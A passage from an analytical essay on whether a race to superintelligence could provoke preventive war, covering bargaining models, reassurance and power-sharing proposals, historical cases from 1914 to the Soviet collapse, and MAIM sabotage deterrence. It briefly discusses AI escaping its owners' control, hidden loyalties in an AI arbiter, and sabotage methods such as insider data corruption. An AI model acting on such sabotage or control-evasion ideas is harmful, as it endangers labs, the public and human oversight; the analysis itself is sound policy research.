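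Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that a state would start such a war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. But states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war that neither side would have started over AI alone.

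Most of the reasons to doubt that a losing state would attack first would weaken at the same time. An obvious intelligence explosion would make superintelligence look real and the leader's work look dangerous, and it would convince the losing state that it had little time left. So a low estimate of the risk today is weak evidence that the risk would be low then.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence means, didn't know about its progress, or thought they could still win. In the first case, there would be no race to win. The second is unlikely because energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal the state's progress. The third requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Spying also creates a dilemma for the leader, because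 rivals can keep up if they can steal its models but have more reason to attack if they can't.

That list leaves out what may be the most common case, a rival that understands the danger and expects to lose but still thinks a war would be worse. Even a state that is behind and has a strong motive to attack might not do so. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

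### What a promise would have to cost

The leader could try to persuade the laggard that it has nothing to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for ways the United States could show that it would not threaten another state's survival, even if its AI made that easy. They call such a threat "trampling". The policy is meant to serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would be terrible for the United States even if it won. It also has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at points designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

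Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a state's behavior today may not predict how it would behave in a future where nobody can resist it. Penalties that look large now may look trivial then. The type shift problem is that the state's intentions can change. An election can replace the people who made the promise, or the prospect of unlimited power can change their minds.

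The simplest method is "tying hands", which means making a promise more damaging to break later. A president could publicly vow to respect other states' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage the country's reputation. The laggard would believe the vow only if that damage outweighed everything that even an aggressive leader could gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments might have no way to punish a state that no longer needed them. Some deterrent would remain, since ruling the world as a hated tyrant is less attractive than growing rich and admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be enough by itself.

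Spending money now to show good faith works even less well. Suppose a peaceful leader would gain 4 from avoiding an attack during the transition, and an aggressive leader would gain 10 because it plans to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive leader would match any payment the peaceful one was willing to make, so the laggard would learn nothing. Ongoing payments have the same flaw if the leader owes them regardless of how it behaves.

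A deposit is more promising because it gives the leader a material reason for restraint that doesn't depend on voters or world opinion. The United States, for example, could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it trampled another state. But assets worth 3% of a country's yearly output today would be worth only 0.3% of it if the economy grew tenfold. The laggard would also have to believe that the leader couldn't seize the deposit, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could probably take it from any government or bank that held it.

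A leader can give private assurances whether or not it means them, so they are weak evidence of its intentions. Regular talks are still useful, because the laggard can learn whether the leader's intentions are changing and the leader can learn whether the laggard believes its assurances. Any promise would also have to cover companies, because a rival may not separate them from the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

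Patell and Guest admit that these measures would probably fail if the laggard were certain that the leader would become dominant and abuse its power. But real governments would be unsure whether AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to subjugate them. Suppose the laggard gives each of the first two a 95% probability and is certain of the third, so that it sees a 90% chance of subjugation. If reassurance lowered its estimate of the third to 70%, the total would fall to about 63%, which is low enough to prevent an attack in the example above. The reassurance might also need to last only until the laggard caught up.

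This is the best reply to premise 2 because it requires much less than perfect trust. It helps least in the case that worries people most, when the leader's advantage is already obvious and only its intentions are in doubt. If the first two probabilities were 100%, the same measures would leave the laggard's estimate at 70%, and it would attack only if s exceeded about 10. The measures would still help in that case, but only if they moved the laggard's estimate that far, and a suspicious government might barely change its mind.

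### Building the limit into the AI

The leader could also try to make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, and it would reassure the laggard completely if the laggard were sure it worked. One version removes the AI's dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another leaves the abilities in place but makes the AI refuse to use them against other states, even when its own government orders it to.

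A modest first step would be to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. The United States has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. This would be more a signal than a guarantee, because developers can't yet make an AI reliably refuse to violate sovereignty, and anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can cheaply retrain it to comply.

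The laggard could rely on a real guarantee only if it verified that every powerful AI it knew about was safe and that nobody had altered it since the inspection. It would also have to rule out secret systems, perhaps by tracking most of the advanced computing in the United States. The United States would resist inspections that might reveal how to build better AI. Special hardware could enforce some limits on what AI systems can do, but it may take several years to develop, and the race might not last that long.

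Even a safeguard that always worked might not cover enough. An AI that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that human engineers turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the safeguard. Developers could in theory train each AI to help build only successors with the same limits. That would make the laggard safer from the leader, but it would increase the risk to everyone from the AI itself, because nobody could easily correct it if its goals turned out to be wrong.

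### Sharing power before it shifts

Cotton-Barratt proposes agreements to share power over AI as well as its benefits. Many people and institutions value power for its own sake, so money alone might not satisfy them. A share of power would also protect the laggard better than a promise of yearly payments, which the leader could break once it was strong enough.

In the worked example, sharing power raises q, the laggard's chance of winning a later war. With c = 0.1 and s = 0, the laggard stops wanting to attack once q is above about 0.32. Its chance started at 0.40, so it could lose some of its present strength and still not want to attack. But it would need to believe that its share of power didn't depend on the leader's goodwill. That would probably require computers on its own soil running models as good as the leader's, and some assurance that the leader isn't hiding better ones. A seat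 on the board of a joint project in the leader's country would offer much less protection, because the leader could expel the laggard.

The leader would also worry that if it handed over its best models, the laggard might use them to overtake it. Small transfers in both directions would be safer than one large one, which fits Fearon's result that states can bargain peacefully over sources of power as long as power shifts in small steps. But if AI capability advances in jumps, it may be impossible to keep those steps small.

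AI might eventually help enforce such a deal. Cotton-Barratt suggests a treaty run by an AI that both sides understand and accept as a fair judge, and AI inspectors that could confirm compliance without revealing other secrets. Both governments would have to believe that nobody had built a hidden loyalty into the judge. They would also have to give it enough control over something valuable, such as computing power, to punish the stronger side. He thinks AI is a long way from earning that trust, and expects the danger to rise before the tools are ready.

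The two states could instead agree not to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9.9 instead of 2, the state would need to be 91% sure. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

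Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that states tend to race when they think the benefits of being first exceed the dangers of rushing, even if both would do better by slowing down together. Cooperation becomes more stable if they come to see the dangers as larger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared dangers could make cooperation possible, although mutual sabotage is the usual result in his model. Whether states race or cooperate therefore depends mostly on what their leaders think they would win. Leaders would see the first superintelligence as a prize if they believed it would obey its owner, but would see a reason to stop if they expected it to escape control.

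Such an agreement would also require each side to believe it could catch the other cheating. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That difference is doubtful at present, because the companies in the race sell their models to the public and use much the same computers for research and business.

Other researchers would rather make an attack less useful. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In the first row of the worked example, the laggard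 would no longer attack if its chance of success fell from 0.4 to below 0.2.

Dispersing and protecting data centres may be the most believable measure, because the laggard can judge the strength of such a network more easily than a future president's intentions. But resilience doesn't reduce the laggard's fear of losing. If the laggard were desperate enough, it might respond to stronger defences with a larger attack.

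## What declining and losing powers have done in the past

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war partly because their leaders thought that waiting would make them weaker. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes had similar reasons to strike a rival, but each time they did not attack. These cases are the best available test of premise 2, that a state expecting to lose will use force while it still can.

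### Germany in 1914

Germany's war plan was to send almost all of its army against France, win quickly, and then turn east before Russia was ready to fight. By 1914 Russia was improving its railways. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, calculated that within two or three years they would be good enough to defeat the plan (Moran, *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, 2002).

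Moltke had wanted an early war since at least December 1912, when he told Kaiser Wilhelm II that war was inevitable and "the sooner, the better". Admiral Müller, who attended the meeting, wrote in his diary entry in *The "War Council" (December 1912)* that it had almost no results and that Moltke had not gone on to propose an ultimatum that would start the war. As late as June 1914, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, rejected a preventive strike because he thought it would topple several thrones.

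Then a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's only important ally. On 6 July Bethmann promised to support whatever Austria decided to do about Serbia. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012) reconstructs Bethmann's reasoning from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. Bethmann hoped for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia that would split Russia from France and Britain. He thought a war with Russia and France was about equally likely, and the general staff told him Germany had a good chance of winning it. Only a world war, with Britain on the other side, seemed too dangerous. He took the risk because he thought Germany's position was already desperate and Russia would only grow stronger.

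The plan for a small war depended on Austria acting before other powers could intervene, but Austria took more than two weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum. Russia mobilised, Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain entered a war that killed ten million people.

Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", but historians still argue about Germany's motive. Fritz Fischer held that Germany deliberately provoked the war to become a world power, while Gerhard Ritter called it defensive. Jarausch takes a position between them. *The New History of World War I* is closer to Fischer, arguing that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and knew the war would probably be long and bloody. If that is right, 1914 is weaker evidence for premise 2, because Germany might have attacked even without fearing decline.

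Other governments had similar fears. A review on the history forum H-Diplo/ISSF reports that Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany had a preventive motive but finds Russian and French leaders thinking in much the same way. *Guilt or Responsibility* describes a wider shift among historians toward explaining the crisis through the actions of several governments. Whether the war was preventive also depends on the definition. Vasquez's *Was the first world war a preventive war?* points out that some scholars count any war in which someone in the attacking state had a preventive motive. Germany easily meets that test, since Moltke was still warning Bethmann on 29 July that the military situation was getting worse by the day. It is harder to show that this fear was decisive, because Moltke had expressed it 19 months earlier and no war had followed.

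Germany was also trying to avoid a much smaller loss than subjugation. Moran argues that nobody was planning to attack it and it stood to lose its freedom to launch bold offensives. So a great power may run enormous risks just to avoid becoming weaker. But Germany's leaders thought they could win, and they waited for a crisis somebody else started. A state losing an AI race might likewise put up with its position for years and then take a reckless risk in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

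### Japan in 1941

Japan had a more definite deadline. In July 1941, after four years of war in China, its troops occupied the south of French Indochina, from which they could threaten the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets and in effect stopped selling Japan oil. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), this cut off 80% of the oil Japan needed. Japan's reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and less if it fought a major campaign.

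The naval balance was also about to get much worse for Japan. In late 1941 Japan's fleet had 70% of the American fleet's tonnage. Japanese planners correctly projected from the two countries' building programmes that the figure would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

On 6 September Japan's leaders met in the presence of the emperor. Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, warned that oil and other war supplies were running down every day (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). The leaders decided to keep negotiating while preparing for war by the end of October (JACAR, *The 6th Imperial Conference*). The staff's written answers for the meeting show that the navy was confident about its opening operations and about intercepting enemy fleets at the existing ratio of strength (ibiblio, *Appendix No 2*). In the same answers, the staff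 proposed no way to make the United States surrender, but hoped that early victories, or the defeat of Britain, would change American public opinion.

Several of Japan's leaders doubted that it could win. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, said he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence about a second or third year. At a meeting on 12 October, the foreign minister still saw room for an agreement with the United States, according to JACAR, but the war minister, Hideki Tojo, opposed further concessions. Tojo became prime minister within a week.

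The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from Indochina and China and left its alliance with Germany and Italy. Japanese leaders feared that if they accepted, Japan would still depend on American oil, and the United States could use that dependence to demand that Japan give up Manchuria and then Korea. This is the kind of commitment problem premise 2 describes. Nagano argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and should therefore fight.

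Had Japan submitted, it would have lost its empire but probably kept its independence. Record concludes that pride mattered along with the threat of economic destruction, since Japan's leaders could not accept becoming a second-rank power dependent on Washington. A modern government could also mistake a severe loss of status for the end of the nation. Premise 2 would then apply to more situations than the bargaining model implies.

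Many American officials thought Japan too weak to attack. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, believed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack to bring anything but disaster. President Roosevelt had predicted in October 1940 that cutting off oil would push Japan into the Dutch East Indies, yet when he discovered that all exports had stopped, he let the embargo stand. The embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it gave Japan a deadline to act. Restrictions on selling chips to China could have a similar effect if they convinced Beijing that it would soon fall too far behind to recover. But they are much less severe than the oil embargo because they don't threaten to stop China's ships and factories.

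### The preventive wars the superpowers did not start

For four years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew the Soviet Union would get them too, and that American cities would eventually be in danger. According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of striking first became widespread and influenced planning. Leaders usually spoke of it cryptically because it violated a strong American belief that the country should never strike first.

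The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The following year the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy, considered war among four options but recommended a rapid military build-up. It estimated that an American atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly favoured starting a war to secure peace in August 1950, the government disowned his remarks. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. A year later he told reporters that preventive war had become impossible because it would leave cities in ruins.

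The United States was losing an enormous advantage, but it expected to remain a superpower afterwards. An attack also would not have brought a quick victory. If AI seemed to make a quick victory possible with few American losses, part of the reason for restraint in those years would no longer apply.

President Kennedy and his advisers next considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or raiding them covertly, the National Security Archive (2001) reports, and American officials discussed the idea with Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader would accept some kind of action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike.

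That October a State Department study advised against changing policy. According to the National Security Archive, the study concluded that a Chinese bomb would mainly deter attacks on China's own territory, and that China would remain far weaker than the United States even with long-range missiles. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) says the study had an immediate impact and that the secretary of state received it favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the next month. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) gives the fullest account of the debate.

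Burdette and Demelash think a war over AGI would be relatively more likely when a country is about to lose a monopoly. The United States was about to lose its nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, so its restraint then is encouraging. Its later restraint towards China is weak evidence about premise 2, because the American government never believed that it would lose its independence if China got the bomb.

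By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China's nuclear sites. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a border island in March, and Moscow used veiled nuclear threats to push Beijing into negotiations. A Soviet intelligence officer asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack, according to the National Security Archive. China agreed to talks, but Mao and other leaders suspected, with little reliable evidence, that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. In October they left Beijing and put China's nuclear forces on full alert, the only time China has done so. CNA, an American research organisation, argues that this greatly increased the risk of an accidental or unintended nuclear war. The crisis ended once the border talks began, but a conclusive settlement took more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's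 *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

China's reaction is especially relevant to an AI race because China was much the weaker side and believed that an attack on its small arsenal might be imminent. Its leaders dispersed, raised the alert level and kept talking. They did not attack first, though they had few weapons to do so.

### How the Soviet Union lost without a major war

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a nuclear superpower losing a long competition. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, inherited a stagnant economy and a military budget it could hardly afford. In 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. The next year he let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, and in 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

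Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic decline. The Soviet Union was falling behind in technology and paying heavily for its empire, so almost any leader would have faced pressure to pull back. Robert English gives more weight to ideas, tracing how a generation of Soviet intellectuals came to see the West as a model and helped shape Gorbachev's policies. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argue that the West looked less threatening than Soviet doctrine claimed, and that nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from invasion while it reformed.

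These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things for a state losing an AI race. If economic weakness was decisive, such a state may retreat whoever leads it, but if Gorbachev's ideas were decisive, a harder leader might have fought. The argument about nuclear weapons is the most worrying for an AI race. It holds that the Soviet Union could give up territory without fearing conquest because it had a nuclear deterrent, and a state that expected AI to disarm it could not count on that protection.

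Soviet leaders also never faced a clear choice between war and collapse. Gorbachev thought reform would save the system. By the time reform was obviously failing, the main threat came from independence movements and political rivals inside the country, and attacking the United States would not have helped. Some officials did try to save the union by force. Soviet troops killed civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, and hardliners attempted a coup in August, but neither effort targeted a foreign rival.

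### How often decline leads to war

Famous wars attract more attention than quiet retreats, so a few chosen cases can make decline look more dangerous than it is. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) tried to avoid this by looking at great powers that declined, whether or not they went to war. It covers 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of states by share of world economic output, a definition the Belfer Center sets out. In 11 to 15 of them, depending on how strictly one counts, the declining power retrenched, meaning it reduced its commitments or military spending to match its means. Faster decline generally led to more retrenchment.

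A later book by the same researchers covers 16 cases and again finds that most declining states cut back promptly and in proportion, according to Defense One (2018). In Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*, Parent calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace" because states knew that a war they started would end badly for them.

This is strong evidence against the idea that declining powers usually fight, but weaker evidence about how states respond to sudden military shifts. Economic rankings change slowly, and a count that begins when one economy overtakes another can leave out a state that attacks because it expects to be overtaken. Not all of the three to seven powers that didn't retrench started wars, so the rate of preventive war must be lower than those numbers suggest.

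In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland studies major wars from ancient Greece to the twentieth century, along with the crises of the Cold War. He finds that the state that starts a major war is typically a dominant military power that expects a deep and probably unavoidable decline. According to a summary of the book on adambrown.info, such a state also considers whether taking a hard line could reverse the decline, how likely that is to cause a war by accident, and how likely the rising state is to attack later. Most of Copeland's cases are wars, so they can't show how often declining powers start them.

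If Copeland is right, China is an unlikely attacker today because it is behind the United States in both AI and nuclear weapons. The United States would fit his theory better if it were about to lose its lead. Russia is harder to classify because it has a large arsenal.

The best-known count is much more alarming. In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found 12 ended in war. But his categories obscure who feared decline. He codes Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as rising powers, although German leaders feared Russia's growth and Japanese leaders feared America's. Joseph Nye made a similar objection about 1914. The choice of cases is also open to dispute, and another review on H-Diplo/ISSF calls Allison's warnings about China overdrawn and dangerous.

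All 12 wars among Allison's cases began before any state had nuclear weapons. He has 14 cases from that period, so 86% ended in war, but neither of the two later cases did. If the old rate still applied, two peaceful outcomes in a row would have only a 2% chance. However, the second case is weak evidence that nuclear weapons made the difference, because it is Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s, when Germany was an ally of Britain and France. Without it, the only later case is the Cold War, and one peaceful outcome would have had a 14% chance even at the old rate.

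### Leaders who gamble to save themselves

A leader may choose a war that is bad for the country because peace would be worse for the leader. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans studied how governments decide to end wars, with the First World War as his main case. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose office but face little further punishment. Highly repressive rulers can often survive a moderate defeat by crushing their opponents. The leaders most tempted to gamble run regimes in between, which exclude much of the population from power but can't fully suppress it. These leaders may face exile, prison or death after a small defeat as well as a large one.

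Suppose a leader expects prison after any defeat. Settling now on poor terms means certain prison, while fighting on gives a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of national catastrophe. Fighting on is better for the leader personally. Goemans finds that Germany's rulers behaved roughly this way, raising their war aims as their prospects worsened because they feared revolution if they gained too little from the war. In later work with Giacomo Chiozza, he finds that leaders at risk of being overthrown by force are also more likely to start conflicts.

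This reasoning could lead a government to attack even if waiting seemed better for the country as a whole. But it depends on what the leader expects to happen to him at home. A ruler with firm control over the army and police could survive losing an AI race, at least until the winner tried to remove him. The reasoning is perhaps more relevant after a limited attack has failed, when a frightened leader may prefer a larger war to admitting defeat.

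### How far these cases apply to AI

A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI would have much more to lose than Germany or Japan did. Bethmann had been told that he could win a continental war, and Japan's leaders could imagine a stalemate in the Pacific. Neither government expected that a mistake could destroy its cities within an hour. As long as the state leading in AI has a secure second-strike capability, the restraint shown after 1945 is a better guide to how its rival would act than the German and Japanese decisions to go to war.

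Other differences make an attack more likely. The declining powers that MacDonald and Parent studied had years to cut commitments and find allies, and the Soviet Union had most of a decade. A laggard facing an intelligence explosion might have months. None of the governments in these cases expected a technology alone to end its independence permanently, so none had to decide whether to risk destruction to prevent that. Japan came closest because it had a deadline and thought submission meant ruin. It attacked an enemy with ten times its industrial capacity.

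So history gives little support to a general rule that losing powers fight, but it can't rule out an attack in the unusual conditions premise 2 describes. There have been only a handful of relevant decisions since 1945, and several involved the stronger side. Even if each decision had carried a 20% chance of war, there would have been about a 41% chance of four in a row ending peacefully.

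## Attacks on a rival's AI programme as the first step to war

A state that decided to use force against a rival's AI programme would probably start with hacking rather than missile strikes. Intelligence services already spy on foreign technology companies and prepare attacks on their computers, so a government could take the first steps without deciding to start a war. The risk of war would come later, if the hacking failed or the victim retaliated.

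### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM, the best-known theory of such attacks, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence first, because a rival that controlled the AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Other states would sabotage the project before the rival could finish it. Since every government can foresee this, none has much reason to try to get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and that governments should work to make it more stable.

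Their ladder of attacks runs from routine spying to open war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a lab's internal messages, hacking researchers' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Using insiders to corrupt training data, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
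| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, as a precedent for covert sabotage. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a lab might never realise someone had attacked it. They doubt that states would need missiles, but think nothing can currently protect above-ground data centres from hypersonic ones. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

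They propose several measures to keep a fight over AI from spreading. Governments would make clear in advance which steps they might take, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a larger war. They would improve their cyber weapons to reduce the need for missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AI, would separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The standoff would be temporary and would give states time to develop better ways of checking on each other.

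### What Delaney's 25% measures

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, restates the theory as three premises and gives each a probability. In his version, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
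- If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM accurately describes events and slows AI by at least six months. This is not the chance of nuclear war, since it covers the cases where the United States gives way.

War is more likely if China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Using the same numbers, the probability of that outcome is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. Many of these cases would not lead to war, because the United States could repair its computers and carry on, or respond with its own cyberattacks. But the 17% excludes sabotage that causes a shorter delay and still provokes a war. Delaney notes that the premises also affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects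 a strong response. He discusses nuclear war as one possible result but gives no probability for it.

Delaney's list of possible attacks includes assassinating AI researchers, using tactical nuclear weapons against AI infrastructure, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States, where the electromagnetic pulse could destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks China is far less likely to choose the more violent options. Still, China could use nuclear weapons to stop the US AI programme before either side had lost a battle.

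### Acting on poor information

A government can sabotage a dangerous project only if it can recognise one. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that spies could do this reliably. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may be invisible from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American models. A state could miss a breakthrough like this, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence. Each side might also attack early simply because it expected the other to.

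Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is months from superintelligence, and that spies raise the alarm in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is only about 16%. That is far too low for the laggard in the earlier worked example to start a war, but it might be enough to justify a cyberattack that seemed low-risk and deniable.

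Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections to reduce it, and expect the final stage of automated research to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a policy. But they accept that poor visibility could drive states to attack early or by mistake, and that possibility is what matters for the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), think a race and a deterrence regime would both make nuclear escalation more likely, but can't tell which is worse.

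Governments would also have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas the leading country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line where a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. They add that a vague threat can also deter rivals. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

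The proposed line is less clear than it sounds because AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues note, and the human share of the work could shrink gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail, early sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. But the victim would have to know who attacked it and why, which is hard to combine with covert sabotage that works best when it goes unnoticed. An attack obvious enough to serve as a warning also puts more pressure on the victim to respond.

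### Reaching targets on another continent

If hacking failed, the attacker might consider bombing the data centres. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models what such strikes would achieve. It includes at least several dozen targets, fewer than Mazarr suggests. In the model, destroying data centres alone has little lasting effect because new chips arrive so quickly. For example, if a country's computing power doubles every year, the chips it adds in the next year will match everything it has today. After a strike that destroyed 90% of its computing power, it would return to its present level in about 11 months if deliveries stayed on schedule. Two years after the strike,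 it would be only about four months behind its original plan.

An attacker could prolong the damage by also destroying advanced chip factories, or by bombing new data centres as they opened. Even so, in the model, attacks launched in the last year before superintelligence delay it by no more than three years. The victim could also nearly cancel the effect of a single round of strikes on data centres and chip factories by giving 90% of its surviving computing power to its leading lab. A Chinese first strike looks almost infeasible in this analysis, because China would have more targets to destroy and less ability to project force overseas.

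Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do enough damage by other means, because security at most AI labs is lax and the supply chains for the best hardware are fragile. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, since it makes racing more expensive and shows how far other states will go. These methods could plausibly delay a rival by a few months. Longer delays would be harder, because each successful hack reveals a flaw that the victim can fix, and a government that needed a delay of several years might run out of covert methods.

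China is less likely to attack American soil with conventional forces because their reach is limited and Beijing would expect the attack to fail. But that limited reach also leaves a desperate government with few options between sabotage and nuclear weapons. Delaney notes the argument that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile. A country that was behind in AI and had decided to go beyond hacking might therefore see limited nuclear use as its most practical option.

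### When the victim hits back

The United States might answer even a cyberattack with force. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project because it sees an imminent threat, and the prospect of sabotage can deter the project even if nobody could identify the saboteur. They regard the bid for dominance as the real aggression, perhaps even an act of war, and expect governments to increasingly accept sabotage as self-defence.

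The United States might retaliate after an attack however well China justified it. China's claim of self-defence could even make matters worse, because China would think the war had begun with the AI project while the United States would think it had begun with the sabotage, and each would feel entitled to strike next.

The victim might also blame the wrong country. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence. An AI system could, for instance, imitate another country's coding style. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to work out who was responsible.

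Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run during a crisis with China, Washington might suspect Beijing. A frightened government could also blame an enemy for an ordinary technical fault.

Many data centres serve armed forces as well as the public, which makes an attack on them harder to interpret. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf, probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Some of the Pentagon's command networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Amazon hosts Maven, an American military AI system, and that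 Ukraine runs its battlefield management system on the public cloud. If China hit an American data centre only to stop a training run, US commanders might lose tools for following events and fear that a larger attack was coming.

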